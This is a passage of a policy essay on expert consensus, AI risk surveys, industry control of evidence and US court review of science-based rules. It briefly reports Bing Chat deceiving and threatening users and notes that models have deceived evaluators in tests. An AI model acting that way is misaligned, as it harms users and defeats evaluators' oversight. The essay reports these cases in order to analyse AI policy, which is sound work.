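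Miller's first condition, "social calibration", is that the experts share basic concepts and standards of evidence, so that they are agreeing to the same thing. By contrast, the consensus document from the 1994 UN population conference in Cairo worked, on one account, only because governments could interpret terms such as "reproductive rights" in their own ways. The second condition, "apparent consilience of evidence", is that several different kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion and that nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it. The last, social diversity, is that the people who agree differ in such things as background, discipline and source of income.

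Stomach ulcers show how a large profession can agree on something false. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors believed that excess acid caused ulcers. Many relied on a prominent scientist's 1954 study that seemed to rule out bacteria, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies had a different reason to favour the acid theory, because one course of antibiotics would replace long-term use of their antacids. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize for their work.

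Miller explains why varied evidence is not enough with an imaginary case in which population studies and chemical studies both find passive smoking harmless, but tobacco companies turn out to have paid for all of them. The evidence still looks varied, but the companies' funding explains the agreement at least as well as the truth does. In a real case from 1956, leading American geneticists signed a joint report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty.

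AI experts only partly meet these conditions. They work in many countries and disciplines, but the companies that sell the most capable models supply much of the data on them and employ many of the leading researchers. If a hundred experts read one developer's test results and conclude that its model is safe, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the test itself. Miller cites a similar example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which followers repeat whatever their guru believes and so add no support to his opinion.

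Surveys have a particular problem with calibration. The social theorist Steve Fuller, whom Miller discusses, points out that pollsters do not check whether everyone understands a question the same way, and that they can change the amount of agreement by rephrasing it. Authors who spend years negotiating the wording of an IPCC report at least have a chance to find out whether they mean the same thing.

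### The surveys of AI experts

For several years the standard reference was a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The group invited people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, responded. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median estimate was a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. These answers are now three years old and predate most of the recent progress.

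The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly and compares experts with the general public and with "superforecasters", people who did unusually well in earlier forecasting tournaments. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had 277 experts: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Fewer than a quarter were computer scientists, whereas AI Impacts surveyed only people who publish AI research.

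In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 79% of them completed all three rounds. Of the 826 invitations the team could track, 20% led to a completed survey. Other participants nominated themselves through a public form or responded to outreach through professional networks.

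### How wording and choice of respondents move the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every *occupation*. The median answers were 2047 and 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

The answers on extinction had a similar flaw. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When AI Impacts asked a different group for the chance that humans' inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the cases in the first, so its probability cannot be higher, and at least one of these figures is a poor guide to what researchers believe.

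Conditional forecasts are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May 2026, reports that experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050. That is the median date assuming AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% chance that a median date implies gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance would then reach 50% in the late 2050s, though medians from a group can be combined this way only approximately. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost, but a footnote sets a different standard of top human performance on most such tasks.

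The Forecasting Research Institute had itself misreported some forecasts earlier. It had asked panelists what share of the panel would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid, but it reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. Someone who expects a quarter of the panel to choose "rapid" may still be almost certain that progress will be moderate. Commenters on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed the error, and the institute corrected it.

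The definition of harm matters just as much. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no further precautions. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5%. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to something like democracy. The financial threshold is far lower than the one for deaths, because $100 billion equals a million deaths only if a life is worth $100,000, and US agencies use values above $10 million when they assess safety rules. The team had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot tests because some AI risks already caused more damage than that each year. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold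 at 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 ranging from 0.01% to 0.35%.

Some of that difference may also be due to who answered. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that each expert rated only the risks in their own specialty. In an earlier tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at about 0.4%. Superforecasters have better records on questions that resolve within a year or two, but no one has a track record of forecasting extinction, so it isn't obvious which group to trust.

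### Where experts agree and where they split

Experts largely agree that AI will have major effects. In the 2026 LEAP survey, they gave an average 70% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would at least match that of a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Superforecasters gave almost the same estimate. Both groups had raised their estimates since the summer of 2025.

Almost all of the 350 foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, thought that governments were failing to keep pace with AI, although they disagreed about most other things. They know more about governments than about neural networks, so they are suitable judges of this question, but not of how models will develop.

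The Delphi study found agreement on who should act. Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus only when more than 60% of the experts chose the median rating and at least 90% were within one point of it. For most risks, the experts agreed by this strict test that developers of general-purpose AI carry a high or primary responsibility. They also gave governments, regulators and standards bodies high ratings for responsibility. But the team observes that disagreement over responsibility is mostly about values, and that more data would not resolve it.

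Experts disagree about the timing of AI progress. In 2025, LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of them said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty. In 2026, the typical expert thought that AGI, if it came this century, had a one in four chance of arriving by 2039 and the same chance of arriving after 2065. Much of the spread comes from individual experts being unsure, so a regulator who hears that "experts are divided" may wrongly picture two confident camps.

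Experts whose forecasts cluster can all be wrong. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured just over three hours at that reliability. In November METR reported that the length of task that models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the task length at 80% reliability grew as fast, it would pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

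Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk. Saeri and colleagues found that expected harm clustered around the middle of their scale, but experts differed sharply on how likely the worst outcomes were. AI misalignment, the risk closest to loss of control, was among the most disputed. On average, experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at about 17% without new precautions, but there are no past cases to check that estimate against. The experts also disagreed on priorities. When each picked three top concerns, only 27% included the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks.

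### What experts think of particular rules

Saeri and colleagues also asked the experts for estimates assuming that governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts evidently think some measures would help, but the team did not specify the measures or ask which would work. An expert who pictured government licences and one who pictured better testing by companies could have given the same answer.

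Researchers have found strong agreement among experts on what AI companies should do. Jonas Schuett and colleagues, in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), sent 50 statements to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied. Of those who replied, 98% agreed that leading developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit their models. The sample was small, and the researchers chose whom to invite. More importantly for legislators, an expert can think audits are good practice and still oppose a law requiring them.

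Other survey questions are closer to regulation but don't concern a specific rule. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists predicted when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model, but not whether one should. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This suggests that support for restraint extends well beyond campaigners. But the combined figure does not show that a majority favoured stopping, and people who want development to slow may disagree about whether to use a reporting duty, a licence or a cap.

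None of these results shows what share of AI researchers would support a compute threshold, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, or a licence for large training runs. Published arguments are a partial substitute, but Bommasani found them divided. The surveys he proposes for NeurIPS would at least show whether researchers change their minds after hearing the other side. He would focus on technical questions, such as which tests of a model to trust, rather than on whether governments should regulate AI now. For thresholds, that would mean asking researchers how many dangerous models a given threshold would miss, and letting legislators decide how many misses are acceptable.

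## Who produces the evidence and who can hold it back

To estimate how many dangerous models a compute threshold would miss, researchers need to know what those models can do, and much of that information belongs to the companies that build them. Tobacco and oil companies had similar private knowledge about the harm their products caused, and they told the public something different from what their own scientists had found.

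### What tobacco companies knew

By the early 1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. In 1953 a group of American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and planned a public relations campaign in response, according to CNNMoney (2006). The next year they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that their adviser, John W. Hill, had persuaded them to fund science rather than avoid it. The money helped amplify the views of scientists who doubted the link.

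Experts reached agreement despite the campaign. In 1957 a study group that included members of the American Cancer Society and the National Cancer Institute concluded "beyond a reasonable doubt" that smoking was a cause of the rapid rise in one type of lung cancer. Two years later, according to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, leading epidemiologists and statisticians rejected the idea that scientists must wait for the last possible piece of evidence before drawing a conclusion. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report confirmed the link.

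In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler ruled that tobacco companies had violated a law against racketeering. She cited internal documents to show that they had recognised the serious effects of smoking decades earlier and knew nicotine was addictive while they denied it in public.

Federal regulation came slowly, beginning in 1966 with a rule that required a one-line warning on cigarette packs. The companies had lobbied for that line instead of something stronger, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a review requested by the state's governor. A bill in South Dakota would have put a skull and crossbones on every pack. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009, 52 years after the study group's statement.

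The tobacco industry also promoted voluntary agreements that it knew were ineffective, partly to prevent effective regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major British tobacco company, that shows this. Nobody can say how much sooner strict laws would have come without the deception, because tobacco also had millions of customers and brought governments a lot of tax revenue.

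### What oil companies knew

In 1968 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade association, received a report it had commissioned that linked rising carbon dioxide levels to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Bommasani and colleagues note that a Stanford engineer later warned the institute's task force that climate change could halt world economic growth. Six months after that warning, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that promoted more use of fossil fuels and played down the climate risk.

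Exxon had its own climate scientists, and in 2015 journalists found company memos showing that it had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause warming with "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, by Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, later compared the company's forecasts with the temperatures that followed and found that 63% to 83% were accurate, depending on the scoring method. That was at least as good as academic and government models. In public, the company exaggerated the uncertainties and criticised climate models, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023).

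The United States first limited greenhouse gases from new cars in 2010, thirty years after the booklet. This delay is harder to blame on concealment. Independent scientists had published forecasts of warming about as good as Exxon's, so governments did not need the company's files, and the Senate's main objections to the Kyoto Protocol were not about the science. But politicians would have found the models much harder to dismiss if an oil company had publicly agreed with the forecasts.

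### Why AI developers control more of the evidence

Independent scientists could study smoking and climate change without the companies' help, because they could survey patients and measure the atmosphere themselves. In AI, outside researchers can test released models, but they usually can't examine unreleased models, training data or records of how people use a product. The UN panel could examine the 2026 incident at OpenAI largely because the companies involved had disclosed it.

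A company can also fix a problem without explaining it. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its causes. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2024 index that scored major developers on how much they disclosed to the public. The average score was 34% for training data, 31% for how they reduced risks and 15% for the effects of their models after release.

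Casper and colleagues argue that even published research is skewed. Researchers can more easily measure whether a chatbot makes openly racist statements than whether it subtly associates some groups with worse traits, so the subtler bias gets less attention. Many computer science professors have taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. A record without accidents can also mislead people. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and those successes made it easier for engineers to neglect warnings.

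None of this shows that AI companies are behaving like tobacco companies, and Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume the two industries have the same motives. Several AI developers have published test results that reflect badly on their own products, including warnings in 2025 about biological weapons. But these disclosures were largely voluntary, so a developer could publish one alarming result and withhold another.

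### How a high bar can keep evidence from being gathered

Casper and colleagues wrote their paper in response to calls for "evidence-based AI policy". They agree that policy needs evidence, but they object to making regulators wait for strong evidence of harm before requiring companies to provide the information that would reveal it. Without that information, regulators may never get the evidence.

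Casper and colleagues' argument depends on distinguishing substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they say it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule would produce more evidence.

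They apply this to compute thresholds, conceding that compute can be a poor proxy for risk. That matters a great deal if a company may not release a model that crosses the threshold. If the company only has to register the model with the government, a badly placed threshold creates unnecessary paperwork for some companies.

They propose 15 goals for regulators. The first is a government institute that studies AI risks. Nine more would have developers register their most advanced systems and document details including the systems' intended uses, internal and outside risk assessments, security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures. Regulators would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's records with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory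 reports of serious incidents.

Mandatory records matter because companies now have a reason not to write down their concerns. An engineer's email about a possible defect can become evidence against the company in a lawsuit, so lawyers advise clients to be careful about what they put in writing. If every developer must keep records, a company gains less by staying silent, and one that took fewer precautions than its rivals will look bad in court.

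This would improve the evidence, but a duty to record risks does not make a company search for them thoroughly. A developer that fears lawsuits could run easy tests and document them fully. Independent assessments would help, but in February 2025 none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues examined fully required them. The table shows how many of the 15 goals each jurisdiction had met by then.

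| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Proposed, in full or in part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only goal that the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom had each met was setting up an AI institute. Only the EU required developers to document their computing power, and only in part. No jurisdiction gave courts the power to compare developers' records. The table is out of date, because California's SB 53, which became law later in 2025, added some of these duties for large developers. The count gives every goal equal weight and does not measure whether regulators learned anything useful from the documents.

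### What should count as evidence

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by seventeen researchers, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopted "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues criticised this call, among others. They thought the article's milestones were too vague to use, and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

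In 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three others published a fuller proposal that moved closer to their critics. They listed their company ties and acknowledged that the tobacco industry had exploited inconclusive studies to delay regulation. They now wanted policy both to follow the evidence and to help produce it faster. They said governments should encourage outside testing before a model's release, require large developers to disclose their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect independent researchers from legal action when they test a model for flaws. They still warned against relying absolutely on training compute to decide who must comply. Casper and colleagues would accept using compute to decide who has a duty to report, so the remaining disagreement is fairly small.

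The California Report takes a broader view of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. In his veto message, he asked for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Bommasani and colleagues responded that evidence includes computer models, simulations, tests in which experts try to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. They write that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode.

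The principle is harder to apply to AI than to that example. Physicists can predict a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, and Exxon's scientists could forecast warming from the physics of the atmosphere, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a larger model will do. When a model deceives its evaluators in a test, regulators learn that deception is possible, but not how often the model will deceive people in ordinary use.

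The lessons drawn from history also depend on which cases one chooses. The report's main warnings come from tobacco, oil and the early internet, whose designers left security weaknesses that became very hard to remove. Its brief success stories are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. None of its cases is a technology that regulators restricted needlessly, and the European Environment Agency's case histories share this weakness. Bommasani and colleagues are still right to reject observed harm as the only admissible evidence, because a government that insisted on it could never act in advance against a catastrophe.

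### The case for proving harm first

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, defends the stricter view in *Rules for Robots*. It wants regulators to show that a problem exists, define the outcome they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. For the first step, regulators would have to explain what caused the problem and show that it was severe or systemic, which would take more than a few alarming anecdotes.

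It argues that hasty rules can create problems. Requiring a licence to build AI products would be hardest on small firms and open-source projects, so it would protect the large companies already in the market. A ban or pause might stop careful developers while careless or hostile ones carried on. And a rule that makes society poorer leaves people with fewer resources to deal with any dangers that appear.

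In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), the investor Martin Casado argues that governments should create new rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. This is sensible, because if a search engine already gives a criminal the same help, a rule that covers only AI models will achieve little.

The point about large firms is a convincing argument against licences, but a weaker one against a duty to report training runs above a threshold that small firms would not reach. The institute itself considers registration less burdensome than licensing, and disclosure more flexible than rules on how a system must work, though it warns about intrusive audits and the loss of trade secrets. Its preferences therefore overlap with those of Casper and colleagues more than either side's rhetoric suggests.

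Its first step is harder to defend when the developers hold the evidence. An agency can't show that a problem is systemic if companies may withhold their test results, and nobody can measure marginal risk without knowing what the newest models can do. The institute also lays out eight scenarios for advanced AI. It argues that markets and resilience should be the default because they clearly beat preventive regulation in four scenarios, while prevention clearly wins in none. But these counts depend on how the possibilities are divided into scenarios. The choice of default should depend on how likely each scenario is and how much would be lost in it.

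Casper and colleagues print quotations from opponents of tobacco, climate and AI rules side by side and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations are strikingly similar, but this doesn't show that people who ask for more evidence are stalling, because honest and dishonest sceptics would use much the same words. The tobacco companies acted in bad faith because they already had the evidence they said was missing. Casado was open about his interest, telling a conference that as a venture capitalist he had a bias and should not be driving the debate (Fortune, 2024). A fairer test is whether someone who asks for evidence also supports ways of getting it. The researchers behind the 2025 proposal pass this test, but a developer that demanded proof of harm while opposing any duty to disclose its test results would fail it.

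### What people cite when they write to regulators

Companies can also influence regulators through the evidence they submit. US agencies usually have to invite and consider public comments on the rules they propose. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision by sending the agency so much technical material that no one else can match it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines comments on AI policy for signs of this.

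The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. After they removed very short comments, near-identical letters from mass campaigns and unusable files, 2,664 remained. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, checked samples by hand, and sorted the sources into research articles, government documents, legal sources and websites. They then estimated how many citations each type of commenter would include in a comment of the same length.

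The table gives their estimates relative to businesses, so a figure of 2 means twice as many citations. An asterisk marks a difference from businesses that could easily be due to chance.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.6* | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 2.8* |
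| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Businesses mostly cited websites, universities mostly cited research, and civil society groups cited a wider mix of sources. Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how often they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do so unusually often. Just 38 organisations, including companies, universities and civil society groups, made 55% of all self-citations. About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, and all types of commenter cited them at similar rates.

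Tran and colleagues conclude that the comments alone give little support for information capture. That is a fair reading of the counts, since businesses did not overwhelm the agencies with citations. But trade associations often speak for the same businesses, and they cited far more law and government material, so companies may leave the citing to their associations. The website category can also include anything from a news story to a detailed technical report.

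The study's title refers to a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen the choices open to policymakers, and "issue advocates", who argue for one of them. Tran and colleagues place civil society groups in the first category and businesses in the second. The data don't support this classification well, because the researchers did not record which policies a comment favoured or how it used its sources. A campaign group can cite many varied sources and still be arguing for a single policy.

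The researchers also could not measure whether any of these citations changed a regulator's mind, and they note that companies have other ways to exert influence, such as lobbying and testifying to Congress. They could not count evidence that companies chose not to submit, so a developer that withheld an alarming test result would look the same in these data as one that never found any.

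## What courts and trade law require before a rule can stand

Agencies cite public comments partly because the people who wrote them can sue. Tran and colleagues describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, and Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. Judges who read that record ask whether a law gave the agency the power to act and whether the agency could reasonably have decided as it did on the evidence it had, but they rarely ask whether scientists agree.

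### How judges review a scientific decision

Most challenges to American regulations rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, under which a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. A judge applying this test asks whether the studies, comments and analyses that the agency had before it, known as the record, can support the decision. She does not decide for herself whether a chemical is dangerous. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court said that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, gives an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reaches a conclusion too implausible to attribute to expertise.

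*State Farm* concerned the Reagan administration's decision to cancel a requirement that new cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, because it had come to doubt that the belts would do much good. The Court held that an agency needs good reasons to cancel a rule, just as it does to adopt one, and that this agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court added that an agency need not prove its new policy better than the old one, but must explain itself in more detail if the new policy rests on findings that contradict its earlier ones.

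The test concerns an agency's reasoning, so an agency can lose if it explains its rule badly, even with a scientific consensus behind it, and can win when it acts while experts are still divided.

### Leaded petrol, benzene and nuclear waste

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) won its case over leaded petrol in that second way. In 1973 it ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, under a Clean Air Act provision that let it control a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Everyone accepted that lead is a poison, but the manufacturers disputed that lead from exhaust pipes was doing any harm on top of the lead people took in from food, water and old paint. No study had isolated the effect of the lead from exhaust.

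A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck the order down. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full court reinstated it by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that to endanger people is to threaten them, so the agency could act before anyone had proved an injury. He wrote that the court would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a law is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain or conflicting. The agency could rely on trends, projections from imperfect data and preliminary results. Wright also thought a small chance of a great harm could endanger the public as much as a large chance of a small harm. This reasoning is close to weighing the two kinds of error by their expected losses.

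The judges who voted to uphold the order disagreed about how closely they should examine the science. David Bazelon thought judges without technical training should insist on an open and well-documented procedure and leave the substance to the agency. Harold Leventhal replied that Congress had told judges to review the substance, so they had to learn enough science to do it. Courts still review both procedure and substance to some extent.

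Congress endorsed Wright's approach in 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare. Between 1976 and 1980, the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37% as refiners sold less leaded petrol. This showed that the agency's inference had been right, though the court had approved it without that evidence.

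The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had less success regulating benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia. In 1978 it cut the limit on workers' exposure from 10 parts per million to 1, averaged over an eight-hour day. The evidence that benzene caused cancer was strong, but it came mostly from workers who had breathed far more than 10 parts per million. OSHA reasoned that the limit should be as low as was feasible for industry, because nobody had identified a safe dose of a carcinogen.

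The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980 by five votes to four, with no majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens, in an opinion that three other justices largely joined, held that OSHA first had to find that the existing limit left a significant risk and that the new one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer caused by a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant and act. Stevens left agencies to decide where in this millionfold range a risk becomes significant. He did not require scientific certainty, and he let agencies make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

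Justice Thurgood Marshall objected in dissent that the available data did not allow a good estimate of the risk at low doses, so the ruling made workers bear the burden of the uncertainty. After years of further analysis, OSHA issued the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987, this time with an estimate to support it. The agency expected 95 extra deaths from leukaemia among every 1,000 workers exposed to 10 parts per million for a whole working life. At 1 part per million it expected 10, still ten times the risk that Stevens had given as an example of a significant one.

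The different outcomes of the two cases can be reconciled. The cases arose under different statutes, and the EPA had argued from incomplete evidence that there was a danger at the levels people were actually exposed to. OSHA had relied instead on a general assumption about carcinogens. An AI regulator that could show that some future model might be dangerous, but had no finding about models near its chosen threshold, would be closer to OSHA's position. Whether it would lose depends on the wording of the statute it acted under.

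In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an optimistic assumption by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste, once sealed in a permanent underground store, would release nothing harmful, although no such store existed and the Commission admitted that it was uncertain. The Court said that when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

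Eighteen days later, the Court ruled against the car-safety agency in *State Farm*, so the justices plainly did not mean that agencies always win on technical questions. That agency had overlooked an obvious alternative, while the Commission had disclosed its doubts and explained why it went ahead. Deference does not favour caution either, since courts have upheld both a restriction on lead and a relaxed view of nuclear waste.

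An agency can win in court by showing that an effect is too uncertain to quantify. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, describes one such case, *Sierra Club v. Department of Energy*. Environmental groups complained that the department had not quantified the effects of emissions in foreign countries. The D.C. Circuit found substantial evidence for the department's conclusion that those effects were too uncertain. Its opinion discusses Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

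### When Congress asks a scientific question

A scientific finding matters most in court when Congress has made it the condition for a rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set standards for pollutants from new vehicles that it judges contribute to dangerous air pollution. In 2003 the agency refused a petition to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It argued that the Act covered local pollution and not the global climate, and that regulation would be unwise anyway because the science was still evolving and the agency preferred other strategies.

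The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five votes to four. *Eliminating the Foundation*, a Harvard legal analysis (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), explains that the Court had "little trouble" concluding that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act. The Court then told the agency to answer the question in the statute, regardless of its other policy preferences. The EPA could decline to act only if it found that the gases do not contribute to climate change, or if it gave a reasonable explanation of why it could not or would not decide whether they do.

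Later decisions have limited what agencies can do with such findings, though they did not dispute the science. In 2014 the Court stopped the EPA from extending a permit programme for large polluters to greenhouse gases in a way that would have covered hotels and office buildings. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) it rejected a plan to shift electricity generation away from coal. It relied on the "major questions doctrine", which requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims a new power of great economic and political significance.

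*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) requires judges to decide for themselves what a law's best meaning is. For the previous forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous law if it was reasonable. Courts still defer to agencies on facts, and on policy where Congress has delegated the choice. Judges therefore decide what "air pollutant" means but still leave it mainly to the agency to estimate how many leukaemia cases to expect at a given dose. Even with good evidence of danger, an American agency that wanted to license large training runs under an old consumer safety law would have to persuade judges that the law's best reading covers them.

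The White House has also changed its instructions to agencies. A 2021 memorandum from President Biden committed them to decisions guided by "the best available science and data". President Trump withdrew it in 2025 and issued an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science". Tran and colleagues note that the order directs agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. Agencies must also be open about uncertainty, and they should rely on highly unlikely and overly precautionary scenarios only where the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise pertinent.

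An executive order can't amend a statute, and this one gives nobody a right to sue over a breach, so *Ethyl* and the Benzene case are still good law. The order has its effect earlier, when officials decide what to propose. Much of the evidence on AI comes from tests of unreleased models that outsiders can't repeat, and the worst scenarios have no measured probability. Strict officials could use the order to disregard both the tests and the scenarios, while more lenient ones could read it as requiring only that they disclose these weaknesses.

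### Undoing a rule while the science holds

In 2009, after *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare and that new vehicles contribute to the danger. This endangerment finding obliged the agency to set emission standards for vehicles. The D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2012, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling. In February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and every vehicle standard based on it.

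When the agency proposed the withdrawal in August 2025, it gave both legal and scientific reasons. It argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding, drawing on a report by five climate sceptics whom the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, had chosen. In September the National Academies, the country's leading scientific advisory body, called the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases "beyond scientific dispute". They also concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and now has even stronger evidence behind it, as quoted in Environmental Defense Fund's *National Academies of Science Report* (2025). According to a timeline by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, a federal court declared in January 2026 that the Energy Department had broken the law on advisory committees, which requires open meetings, open records and a fair balance of views.

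The final rule omitted the scientific argument. Inside Climate News' *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* quotes a footnote in which the agency says it did not rely on the five scientists' report. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who had organised a rebuttal by 85 researchers, thought the agency dropped the report because it "couldn't defend it in court".

EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), a fact sheet on the final rule, gives two grounds instead: that Congress never authorised vehicle standards aimed at global climate change, and that such standards are futile because they have no material effect on the climate. The EPA also invokes the major questions doctrine to support its reading of the law. It did not adopt the other grounds in its proposal.

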